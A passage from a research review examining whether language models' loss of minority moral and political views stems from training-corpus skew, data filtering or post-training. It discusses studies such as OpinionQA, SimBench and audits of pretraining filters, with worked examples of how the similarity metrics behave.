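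Llama 3 70B was one exception. It correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open corpus that stands in for its undisclosed training text, and at 0.48 with the Democrats in the survey. That difference is small enough to be chance. Xu and colleagues warn against using the size of correlations alone to judge what a model is closest to. Their results show why, since GPT-4o and Google's Gemma correlated significantly with Dolma, although neither developer has disclosed what its model trained on. The match may reflect a lean that most large web corpora share.

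We can also learn little about rare views from their method, because it averages the scores. A corpus in which every document is neutral on the death penalty would average 3, and so would a corpus split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents. The method would give both the same probability of support, 50%.

All eight models in the study had been through post-training, so the results can't separate its effects from those of pretraining. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between Olmo's stances and its post-training data, but the SFT data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10. They also cite *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that post-training shifts opinions relatively little. But that study's main experiment changed the pretraining text and didn't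 turn a base model into an assistant.

### Changing the text

Feng and colleagues ran a test of cause and effect, which the correlational studies can't provide. They continued pretraining two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which learns by filling in missing words), on six collections of text. Three came from news outlets and three from Reddit, and each set included one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection. They then scored the models on the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to place a respondent on a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10.

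The models generally moved in the direction of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which took its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On the social scale, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, didn't push the model to either extreme.

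This supports part of the corpus explanation, since changing the text changed the model's positions without any preference training. Most of the shifts were small, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a sign that a model's initial leaning is hard to change. If they are right, adding a modest amount of minority writing late in training might achieve little. But the experiment used models far smaller than today's assistants, and it measured average positions, which don't show how varied a model's answers are or whether the less common ones have disappeared.

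### What filters remove before training

To build training text, developers usually start from a web archive such as Common Crawl and filter out pages that look offensive or badly written. Any skew in the text may therefore come partly from developers' choices, not only from who writes online.

The best-known example is C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl. They removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, law and politics, and some discussed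 same-sex marriage.

The filter doesn't explain most of the scarcity, though. After filtering, 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share before the blocklist was only about 0.11%, so removing the blocklist would less than double the share. The rest of the shortfall must come from who publishes web pages, C4's other filters, or errors by the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets, and these don't read much like web pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora.

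Filters for "quality" remove far more text than filters for offensiveness. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The toxicity classifiers removed under 1% and the word lists at most about 4%, while the two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. The filters were also biased in different directions. One blocklist removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, whereas both quality filters removed mentions of men more often.

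A quality filter compares a page with text that developers already trust. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular news pages from random web text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. The individual effects were modest. A doubling of local home values added about one percentage point, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

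The effect of subject and style on the filter's scores may matter more for moral views. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. People often explain an unusual moral conviction through their own experience, so a filter like this would probably score a news report about a moral minority higher than an essay by one of its members. The filter gave similar scores to factually reliable and unreliable news sites.

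A more recent audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual-word blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they read. One hostile sentence about Democrats and asylum seekers passed all four pretraining filters, but all three guardrails marked it unsafe. One annotator objected that removing it would mean losing a political point of view. A view that passes the pretraining filters can therefore still be lost when a developer screens the finished assistant's answers, and neither skewed training text nor post-training explains that loss.

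These audits count dialects, authors' neighbourhoods and mentions of groups. A filter that removes a group's writing changes the mix of moral views only if that group's views differ from everyone else's, and none of the audits measured that. Where stances can be compared, filtering seems to matter less than expected. Ceron and colleagues found that differently curated corpora leaned the same way on all eight policies, and the two they describe as least curated, the Pile and RefinedWeb, had higher left-to-right ratios than Dolma 3. But the corpora also draw on different sources, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

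### The missing count of moral positions

A search found no direct count of moral positions in a pretraining corpus. The nearest result is in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which finds that base models' internal activations distinguish five kinds of moral concern, including care and loyalty. That suggests the training text contains enough moral language for a model to learn these categories, but it doesn't show how many documents defend a particular position. Surveys of models also find some groups that every tested model represents poorly. Scarce text would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

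Rare positions are hard to count with the methods that work for political parties. If one document in 100,000 defended antinatalism, the Dolma 3 sample of about 474,000 documents would contain roughly five. A classifier that wrongly flagged one document in a thousand would add more than 470 false matches. A keyword search like the one Xu and colleagues used could narrow the sample first, but it would miss documents that argue for the position without naming it.

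A count of documents would also need adjusting before it could be compared with a model's answers. Pretraining penalises errors on each token, so a book-length defence of a view has more influence than a short comment, and developers increase a text's influence further when they repeat it. Many documents that mention an unpopular position are reporting or attacking it. For a useful count, researchers would separate these from documents that argue for the position, then compare the result with survey responses to the same question.

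## Multiple-choice surveys of base and post-trained models

Opinion polls measure how people's views are split, which most of the corpus studies don't. Researchers can put a poll's questions to a base model and a post-trained one and compare each model's answers with the public's. The post-trained model's answers usually differ more from the public's, with most of the probability on one or two options. This is weaker evidence that post-training suppresses views than it seems, because base models' answers to these questions are often close to random and so are a poor record of the views in the training text.

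### Reading opinions from answer letters

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the method that became standard. They gave a model a poll question with lettered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They then left out the "Refused" option and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. If the remaining options A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the model's opinion distribution is 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%.

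This method needs no sampling, so in principle a view with a 0.2% share is as easy to measure as one with 40%. But the companies' interfaces returned only the most likely tokens, so the researchers had to use an upper bound for the probability of any missing answer letter. The rescaling also hides the total probability the model put on the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues report that this total averaged at least 30%.

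The prompt also includes the view, so a model can pick a total ban on abortion from two options even if it is unlikely to raise that view unprompted.

### OpinionQA

Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls that Pew Research ran in the United States. Some are moral, such as whether it is appropriate to engineer animals to grow organs for transplant, but many are about politics, technology or daily life. The researchers compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

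Their similarity score takes the order of the options into account. It starts from the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing this distance by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. Losing a rare view barely lowers the score. If a model matches the public except that the 5% at one end of a four-point scale have moved to the next option, it still scores 0.983.

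The best-known result compares davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Similarity to very conservative respondents is 0.772 for davinci and 0.661 for text-davinci-003, while similarity to very liberal respondents is 0.768 and 0.711. The tuned model is less similar to both groups, but the drop is about twice as large for very conservative respondents. The tuned model also typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers converged on the most common answers of liberals and moderates, including near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden.

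However, davinci isn't the base model of text-davinci-003. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 by improving text-davinci-002, which it had trained from a different model, code-davinci-002. The dataset contains some better comparisons:

| Comparison | Very conservative | Very liberal | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci → text-davinci-003 | 0.772 → 0.661 | 0.768 → 0.711 | Different base models |
| text-davinci-002 → text-davinci-003 | 0.734 → 0.661 | 0.761 → 0.711 | Same line, both tuned |
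| ada → text-ada-001 | 0.811 → 0.702 | 0.791 → 0.688 | Probably matched |
| j1-grande → j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.805 → 0.778 | 0.780 → 0.782 | Matched, but j1-grande may already have had some tuning |

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT alone, so the second row is the closest this table comes to testing preference optimisation. In that row, similarity falls for both groups, while it hardly changes for the AI21 pair. The effect of tuning on these scores therefore varies, probably with the developer's data and methods.

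Telling a model whose views to take helped only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They specified the group through an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and counted whichever worked best on each question, which raises every model's score. When steered towards conservatives, davinci scored 0.845 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.748. When steered towards liberals, they scored 0.828 and 0.773. Most groups gained by similar amounts, so the models still represented some groups much better than others. In the AI21 pair, though, the tuned model was slightly better at taking on both conservative and liberal views, so tuning doesn't always reduce steerability.

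### Groups that base models match poorly

OpinionQA also seems to support the corpus explanation, because some groups score lower even with base models. Davinci scores 0.770 for people over 65 and 0.795 for people under 30, and 0.777 for the widowed and 0.795 for people who have never married. Post-training can't have caused gaps already present in a base model, and older people plausibly write less of the web. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar pools of internet writers.

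*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* also lists people who often attend religious services among the groups that every model represents poorly, but its scores don't support skewed training text as the cause. All four base models match people who attend more than once a week slightly better than people who never attend (0.784 and 0.782 for davinci), while text-davinci-003 matches them worse (0.689 and 0.700). Any disadvantage for the very religious therefore seems to arise during post-training, at least in OpenAI's larger models.

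### Better-matched pairs

Sorensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, including Llama, Llama 2 and Gemma, whose developers had released base versions. They used 120 personality items and 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international polls, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable. They began each prompt with a few worked examples to get base models to answer with a letter, and averaged the results over five prompts with randomly chosen example answers.

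They measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is 0 when the distributions are identical. The table shows their results for American respondents, whose own answers had an average entropy of 0.99.

| Model | Distance from Americans | Entropy | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.45 |
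| Alpaca (tuned Llama) | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Tulu (tuned Llama) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.37 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.36 | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Each tuned model's answers are further from Americans' answers than its base model's are. Alpaca and Tulu had instruction tuning but no preference optimisation, so SFT alone can have this effect, and the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the training examples. The only exception anywhere in the study was a GPT-3 pair on the personality items, and Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that one model was the base of the other.

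The entropy column shows that base models spread their answers more evenly than Americans do, and that the tuned models other than Alpaca spread them less evenly. An even split over four options has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. The questions don't all have four options, but the base Llama and Gemma figures are suspiciously close to that value.

For the control in the last column, Sorensen and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the options, which keeps the entropy the same but breaks any link between an option's meaning and its probability. Shuffling didn't narrow the gap between base and tuned models, though it should have if tuned models were further from people because they favoured unpopular answers. The gap stayed at 0.16 for both Llama 2 13B and Gemma, and grew from 0.14 to 0.17 for Tulu.

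So concentration alone can explain why the tuned models score worse on these questions. They don't seem to be any worse at identifying which answers are popular, since shuffling worsens the scores of the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 13B by the same 0.14. Sorensen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that entropy explains some of the similarity between models and people and that the rest needs more study.

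Tuning also concentrates answers to questions that don't involve opinions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) had 15 pairs of base and tuned models choose among 30 whole numbers and computed the exact probabilities. Several base models chose almost evenly, and the base version of OLMo 2 7B had a total variation distance of only 0.063 from a uniform distribution. Tuning concentrated the choices in all 15 pairs, and the tuned Gemma 3 4B reached 0.966 out of a maximum of 0.967. Raters are unlikely to have objected to most of the numbers, so some of the narrowing of moral views may come from a general tendency to settle on one answer.

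### The uniformity objection

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) raise the main objection to all these comparisons in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They argue that base models' answers to multiple-choice surveys mostly reflect the letters and order of the options, and that almost no other pattern remains once researchers correct for this.

They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. Nearly all census respondents say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, while the question about sex divides them almost in half. Yet any given base model spread its answers about as evenly on one question as on the other. Every model had a substantial bias related to the letter A, and many smaller ones strongly favoured whichever option carried it. When option B was relabelled "I", small models favoured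 "I" instead, perhaps because English sentences so often begin with that word.

To cancel out these biases, the researchers averaged each model's answers over all possible orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many. The base models' averaged answers were close to uniform on every question, whatever the model's size. All the models' answers, including those of the tuned models, were closer to uniform than to the census results for the country or any state.

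A model that answers uniformly will look most like whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. In the Pew polls, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the income, ideological and religious groups with the most uniform answers were people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models match these same groups best. The age and marital groups with the least uniform answers were people over 65 and the widowed. Older people may still be scarce in the training text, but the OpinionQA scores are no longer good evidence of this.

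Two details in OpinionQA itself support the same conclusion. Base models put between 13% and 21% of their probability on "Refused", compared with 1.5% of people, and a model that spread its probability evenly over four answers and a refusal would put 20% on the refusal. And when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, the most representative of the nine models was ada, by far the smallest. The main trends survived the shuffling, which they took as a sign that their results were robust, but they used a single random order for each question, which moves a bias towards option A onto a different answer without removing it.

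### Why a guesser scores well

Suppose people split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over four answers to a moral question.

| Respondent | Answers | TVD from people | Share for the 5% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Always gives the majority answer | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Copies people but drops the rarest view | 55 / 30 / 15 / 0 | 0.05 | 0% |

The guesser looks more representative than the model that always gives the majority answer, even though the guesser uses no information about the question and the majority model correctly identifies the most popular answer. The comparison also depends on the measure. If the answers form a scale in the order shown, the two models tie at 0.75 on OpinionQA's similarity score. The model with the best TVD in the table has lost the minority view completely.

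The guesser also gives the 5% view five times its real share. If post-training then made its answers match the public's exactly, the view would fall from 25% to 5% of answers, and a researcher comparing the two stages would see what looks like fivefold suppression. A fall after post-training is not evidence that post-training removed a view unless the base model's share reflected something it had learned.

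### How far the objection reaches

Near-uniform answers show that the survey method fails to reveal base models' opinion distributions, not that the models have none. If a model gave the option labelled A 90% of its probability on every two-option question, its answers averaged over both orders would split 50–50, whatever it had learned from its training text. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem of option order by asking for answers in the model's own words. The census questions are also an odd test, since they are about a person the prompt doesn't describe, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results from opinion polls.

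Sorensen and colleagues' shuffling control suggests that their base models were doing more than guessing. Shuffling increased the distance between the base Llama 2 13B and people from 0.37 to 0.51, but it wouldn't change the distance for a model that guessed uniformly. Some of the increase could still come from a bias towards A, if people also tend to choose the answer that pollsters list first.

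The order of the options also affects tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models were about as biased toward the letter A as base models, and that their answers, averaged over different orders, were generally more evenly spread than the census responses. A tuned model might therefore put 99% on one option in any given order but choose a different option when the order changes. The concentration in OpinionQA may be partly a preference for a letter or position, which wouldn't tell us which views the model had lost.

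### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, ran a much larger comparison. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion polls, economic games and moral dilemmas, and tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of people's answers. Their score deals with part of the uniformity objection by using a guesser as its zero point:

100 × (1 − model's TVD ÷ uniform guesser's TVD)

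A perfect match scores 100. In the example above, always giving the majority answer would score −67.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had the top score, 40.8. The best ordinary base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, barely better than guessing. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions where people disagreed to different degrees. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, tuning lowered scores. The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94.

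They interpret this as a trade-off in which tuning makes models better at following instructions but discards the diversity of views that base models learned. To estimate the two effects, they fitted one regression for how tuning changes the entropy of a model's answers and another for how entropy and tuning affect its score. Tuning lowered normalised entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so the lost entropy lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Tuning's remaining effect, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following, raised the score by 6.5 points, for an overall gain of 4.7 points.

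### Could guessing produce the trade-off?

Because of where SimBench sets its zero point, the uniformity objection doesn't apply to its overall scores, but it does apply to the comparison by level of disagreement. For numerical stability, Hu and colleagues divided a model's TVD by the guesser's average TVD over a whole dataset, not by the guesser's TVD on each question. A guesser therefore scores well above zero on questions where people are evenly split and well below zero where they agree.

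To see how much this could matter, take a typical average TVD for the guesser of 0.335 and replace a base model that guesses with a tuned model that always gives the popular answer:

| People's split | Guesser's score | Majority answer's score | Apparent effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | −34 | 85 | +119 |
| 75–25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 55–45 | 85 | −34 | −119 |

The effect of tuning changes sign at a 75–25 split, which has a normalised entropy of 0.81. Hu and colleagues found the change at about 0.8. The match is probably partly luck, because many of their questions have more than two options and their tuned models didn't simply give the most popular answer. But a base model that guessed and a tuned model that had learned only the majority view would produce the same pattern, even though the base model had learned nothing about how people disagree.

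Their base models didn't answer purely at random, since most scored above zero overall. The trade-off may well be real, but it can't establish that base models represent minority views in close to the right proportion.

In the 95–5 row, the score rises by 119 points as the minority view goes from 50% of answers to none. Tuning improves SimBench scores most on questions where one side is a small minority, and a model can get much of that improvement by never giving the minority's answer.

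### Two ways of asking

SimBench has another problem as a comparison of training stages, because Hu and colleagues questioned base and tuned models differently. They read base models' opinions from the probabilities of the answer letters, while they asked tuned models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option. This compares emulation by base models with estimation by tuned models, the task tuned models tend to do better.

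Hu and colleagues chose these methods because each suited its type of model. When they tested letter probabilities on tuned models, every model they checked scored much worse, often far below zero, while base models did reasonably well. If the researchers had used letter probabilities throughout, tuning would have looked harmful in many of the pairs where it now looks helpful. The 6.5-point gain therefore includes the effect of changing methods, which their analysis can't separate from better instruction-following.

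The 1.7-point loss probably understates how much tuning narrows default answers, because tuned models can describe a spread of views without reproducing it in their answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 trials, although it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. On 100 OpinionQA questions, the TVD from the real poll was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 different people and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly. Varying the wording and the order of the options cut the error of the simulated people by 21%, so part of the collapse depended on the particular prompt.

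*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that this knowledge survives tuning. It compared base and tuned models on real-world distributions. In each family, the tuned version did at least as well overall as the base version, although every model did poorly.

The SimBench scores for OLMo 2 at each stage of training need the same caution:

| Model size | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
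|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 |

Scores fall after SFT at all three sizes, which fits poorly with the idea that only preference optimisation causes the loss of minority views. But Hu and colleagues also switched methods at SFT, so scores may have fallen partly because the models were still bad at stating percentages. The method stayed the same from SFT to DPO, and the two larger models improved over that step. However, these models could still give a narrower range of answers by default, even though their estimates improved.

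Training on a different kind of data may avoid the narrowing. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the standard tuned version. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur, like base models, did best on questions where people disagreed. This fits the prediction that SFT reproduces the spread of answers in its examples, though Centaur could also do well on divided questions by spreading its answers nearly evenly across the options.

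SimBench's results for individual datasets and groups may be more relevant to minority moral views than its averages. The five best models, all tuned, predicted opinion polls better than moral dilemmas, and they often did worse than guessing on questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs. Their accuracy also fell when the prompt specified a demographic group, most of all when it specified how religious the group was. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment training makes it harder for models to simulate unusual or disapproved-of perspectives. Their explanation is plausible, but without matching base models to compare, a shortage of such perspectives in the training text could explain the results equally well.

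## Written answers and moral dilemmas

A base model's choice of answer letter can depend more on how the options are labelled and ordered than on the question. Written answers avoid this problem because the model never sees the options. They also let a model give several views at once, so the results depend more on how researchers count them.

### Base models in an interview

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They used 59 questions from a 2019 Pew poll about economic inequality, each with four possible answers. They collected 100 written answers to each question for the American public in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. To tell a base model which group to represent, they began the interview with an exchange in which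 the participant mentioned, for example, being a Democrat.

A judge model then matched each written answer to one of the four options or marked it as unusable. It agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200 answers. It marked between 13% and 21% of the base models' answers as unusable, and the researchers left these out. If unusual views are harder to match to an option, this step removed some of them.

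The table shows the average distance from people's answers. Wasserstein distance counts steps along the answer scale, while total variation distance (TVD) ignores the order of the options.

| Model | TVD, base | TVD, post-trained | Wasserstein, base | Wasserstein, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.443 | 0.643 |

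In every pair, the base model came closer to people than its post-trained version did, for the general public and for all six groups, on both measures. The two versions didn't get the same prompt, but the differences should mostly have helped the post-trained models. For the general public, their instructions even asked for responses that reflect the full range of American opinion. Even so, two answers from a post-trained model overlapped 8 to 14 times as much in their two-word phrases as two answers from its base model.

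### Better than an even guess?

Assigning equal probability to each of the four options gives an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.271 from people's answers, slightly better than the Olmo 3 32B base model. Across seven conditions, the three base models do better than this baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons on TVD, but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, where the baseline averages 0.582.

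The measures can give different results. Suppose again that people split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% along a scale, and that a model splits 20%, 60%, 15% and 5%. The model and the even guess both have a TVD of 0.30, but the model's Wasserstein distance is 0.30 and the guess's is 0.75. Like the model in this example, the base models seem to get the shares wrong but place their answers in roughly the right part of the scale.

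On TVD, the base models always beat an even guess for Democrats and very liberal people, and never for Republicans or very conservative people. This difference comes mostly from the guess, not from a political skew in the base models. Democrats and very liberal people are less evenly divided on these questions, so an even guess is further from their answers. The Olmo 3 32B base model was about equally far from very liberal people (0.281) and very conservative people (0.284).

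The comparison is also slightly unfair to the base models, because the guess has no sampling error. With 80 usable answers, a model whose true probabilities were split evenly four ways would typically appear about 0.08 away from an even split by chance.

The differences between groups are stronger evidence that the base models do more than guess. A model that only guessed would give every group the same answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of groups, both in people's answers and in each model's. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

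Four of the six groups are political, so a model could get a fairly high correlation by reproducing little more than the similarity between Democrats and very liberal people. Sampling error makes groups look more different than they are. Two sets of 80 answers drawn from the same even distribution have an average TVD of about 0.11, so the base models may really shrink the differences to less than 70%.

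The exaggeration in post-trained models can hide the views of people who disagree with their own group. If a model makes conservatives seem more uniformly conservative than they are, its answers leave out conservatives who want higher taxes on the rich. The post-trained Qwen3 did worst on very conservative people, with a TVD of 0.597.

These results largely rebut the claim that base models merely guess, since the models' answers change with the question and the respondent in roughly the right way. But they don't show that base models express rare views as often as people do. A TVD of 0.25 means that a quarter of a model's answers would have to move to another option to match people's, and an error that large could easily hide the loss of a view held by 4% of people.

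Post-trained models did much better when they stated percentages directly. The post-trained Olmo 3 32B had a TVD of 0.185 on this task, compared with 0.427 for its written answers and 0.223 for the percentages its base model gave. In the 7B pair, the base model was slightly better at stating percentages, with a TVD of 0.278 compared with 0.285 for the post-trained model. So, at least in the larger models, post-training narrowed the answers without removing the models' information about how opinion divides.

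### Both sides in one answer

Grief-Albert and colleagues' judge assigned each answer to a single option, so an answer that presented two views could count for only one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from counting only one view per answer. The paper compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and on 50 open-ended questions. The base model's answers to the disputed questions averaged 37 words, compared with 412 for the chat model.

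GPT-4 labelled each answer to a disputed question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. The chat model's five answers to a question were also more likely to take the same stance than the base model's.

The researchers then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and, separately, how much of it the chat answer covered. Base answers containing a lot that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. Some base answers weren't answers at all, such as a fragment of computer data. The researchers conclude that post-training mostly filtered out poor answers and combined the good ones.

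They also had the base model imitate the chat model by giving it worked examples and a summary of the target answer. On the open questions, the base model's closest attempts were about as similar to the chat model's answers as those answers were to one another. This suggests that the chat model's answers were already within the base model's range. The experiment doesn't test whether the chat model would still give every view that the base model gave, which matters more here.

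### A position that neither side holds

The argument is convincing for a view that makes up one side of a familiar debate, but much weaker for a view outside the debate. Suppose a base model is asked whether governments should pay couples to have more children, and 48% of its answers say yes because the population is ageing, 48% say no because of the cost, and 4% say no because it is wrong to bring children into the world. Suppose also that after post-training, the model always presents the arguments about ageing and cost.

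The antinatalist view would have gone from 4% of answers to none, but the labels couldn't show this loss because antinatalists are in the same category as people who object to the cost. GPT-4 would label all the new answers "both", which would look like a gain in pluralism.

Comparing the content of the answers could in principle detect the loss of a rare view. But the researchers drew only five answers per question, and five answers would miss a 4% view 82% of the time. Their sampling temperature of 0.5 would have made rare views even rarer. The result also depends on what GPT-4 considers a helpful answer. GPT-4 has itself been through post-training, and if it rated an unusual moral argument as unhelpful, the loss of that argument would look like the removal of a poor answer.

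The researchers conclude only that they found no sign, on these questions, that post-training systematically suppresses particular viewpoints. They note that their analysis doesn't cover viewpoints the base model already lacks, so the skew in the training text could be large even if they are right about post-training.

### How many views one answer covers

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise the yes-or-no questions as unrealistic and instead let people define the range of views. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 questions about politics and values. Participants wrote their view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if its average rating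 from that group was at least 4.

On gun control, this method found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to own guns. An answer covering only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by its number of supporters, the same answer would score about 0.66.

The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged 0.39. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and a typical answer covered two or three. A longer answer can therefore present both sides and still leave out most viewpoints. Taking the best answer from any model for each viewpoint raised the score to only 0.687, so almost a third of the viewpoints were not represented well by any model.

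But these low scores aren't good evidence that models neglect minorities in particular. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by its number of supporters, the average score was 0.48. Answers that always covered just the largest group would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. The models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups. People might also mark an answer down for presenting their view next to others they reject.

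The study probably missed the rarest views too. Each question had about 60 participants, so a view that 1% of Americans hold would be absent from the sample more than half the time and would otherwise usually have a single supporter. Since none of the eight models was a base model, the study also can't show whether the missing viewpoints disappeared during post-training or were never common in the training text.

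*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split real crowd responses into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. A model might therefore mention a minority view in reply to a neutral question but omit it when the user has already taken a side.

### Everyday dilemmas

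Post-trained models also give a narrow range of moral judgements. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, didn't want to pay for a brother's graduate school. Each dilemma came with an average of 32 judgements from other users. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the dilemmas to remove signs that they came from the forum, to make models less likely to rely on remembered threads. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

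For each dilemma, the researchers compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that rated it acceptable. The average difference was 0.25 for the GPT models, which did best, and 0.22 when the researchers pooled answers from all ten models. Differences were small when people nearly all agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models when people were almost evenly split.

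An average difference of 0.25 is unimpressive. The preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%. If each dilemma's agreement is taken as the midpoint of its band, a model that always gave the majority's judgement would have an average difference of 0.25, as would one that called behaviour acceptable half the time without reading the dilemma.

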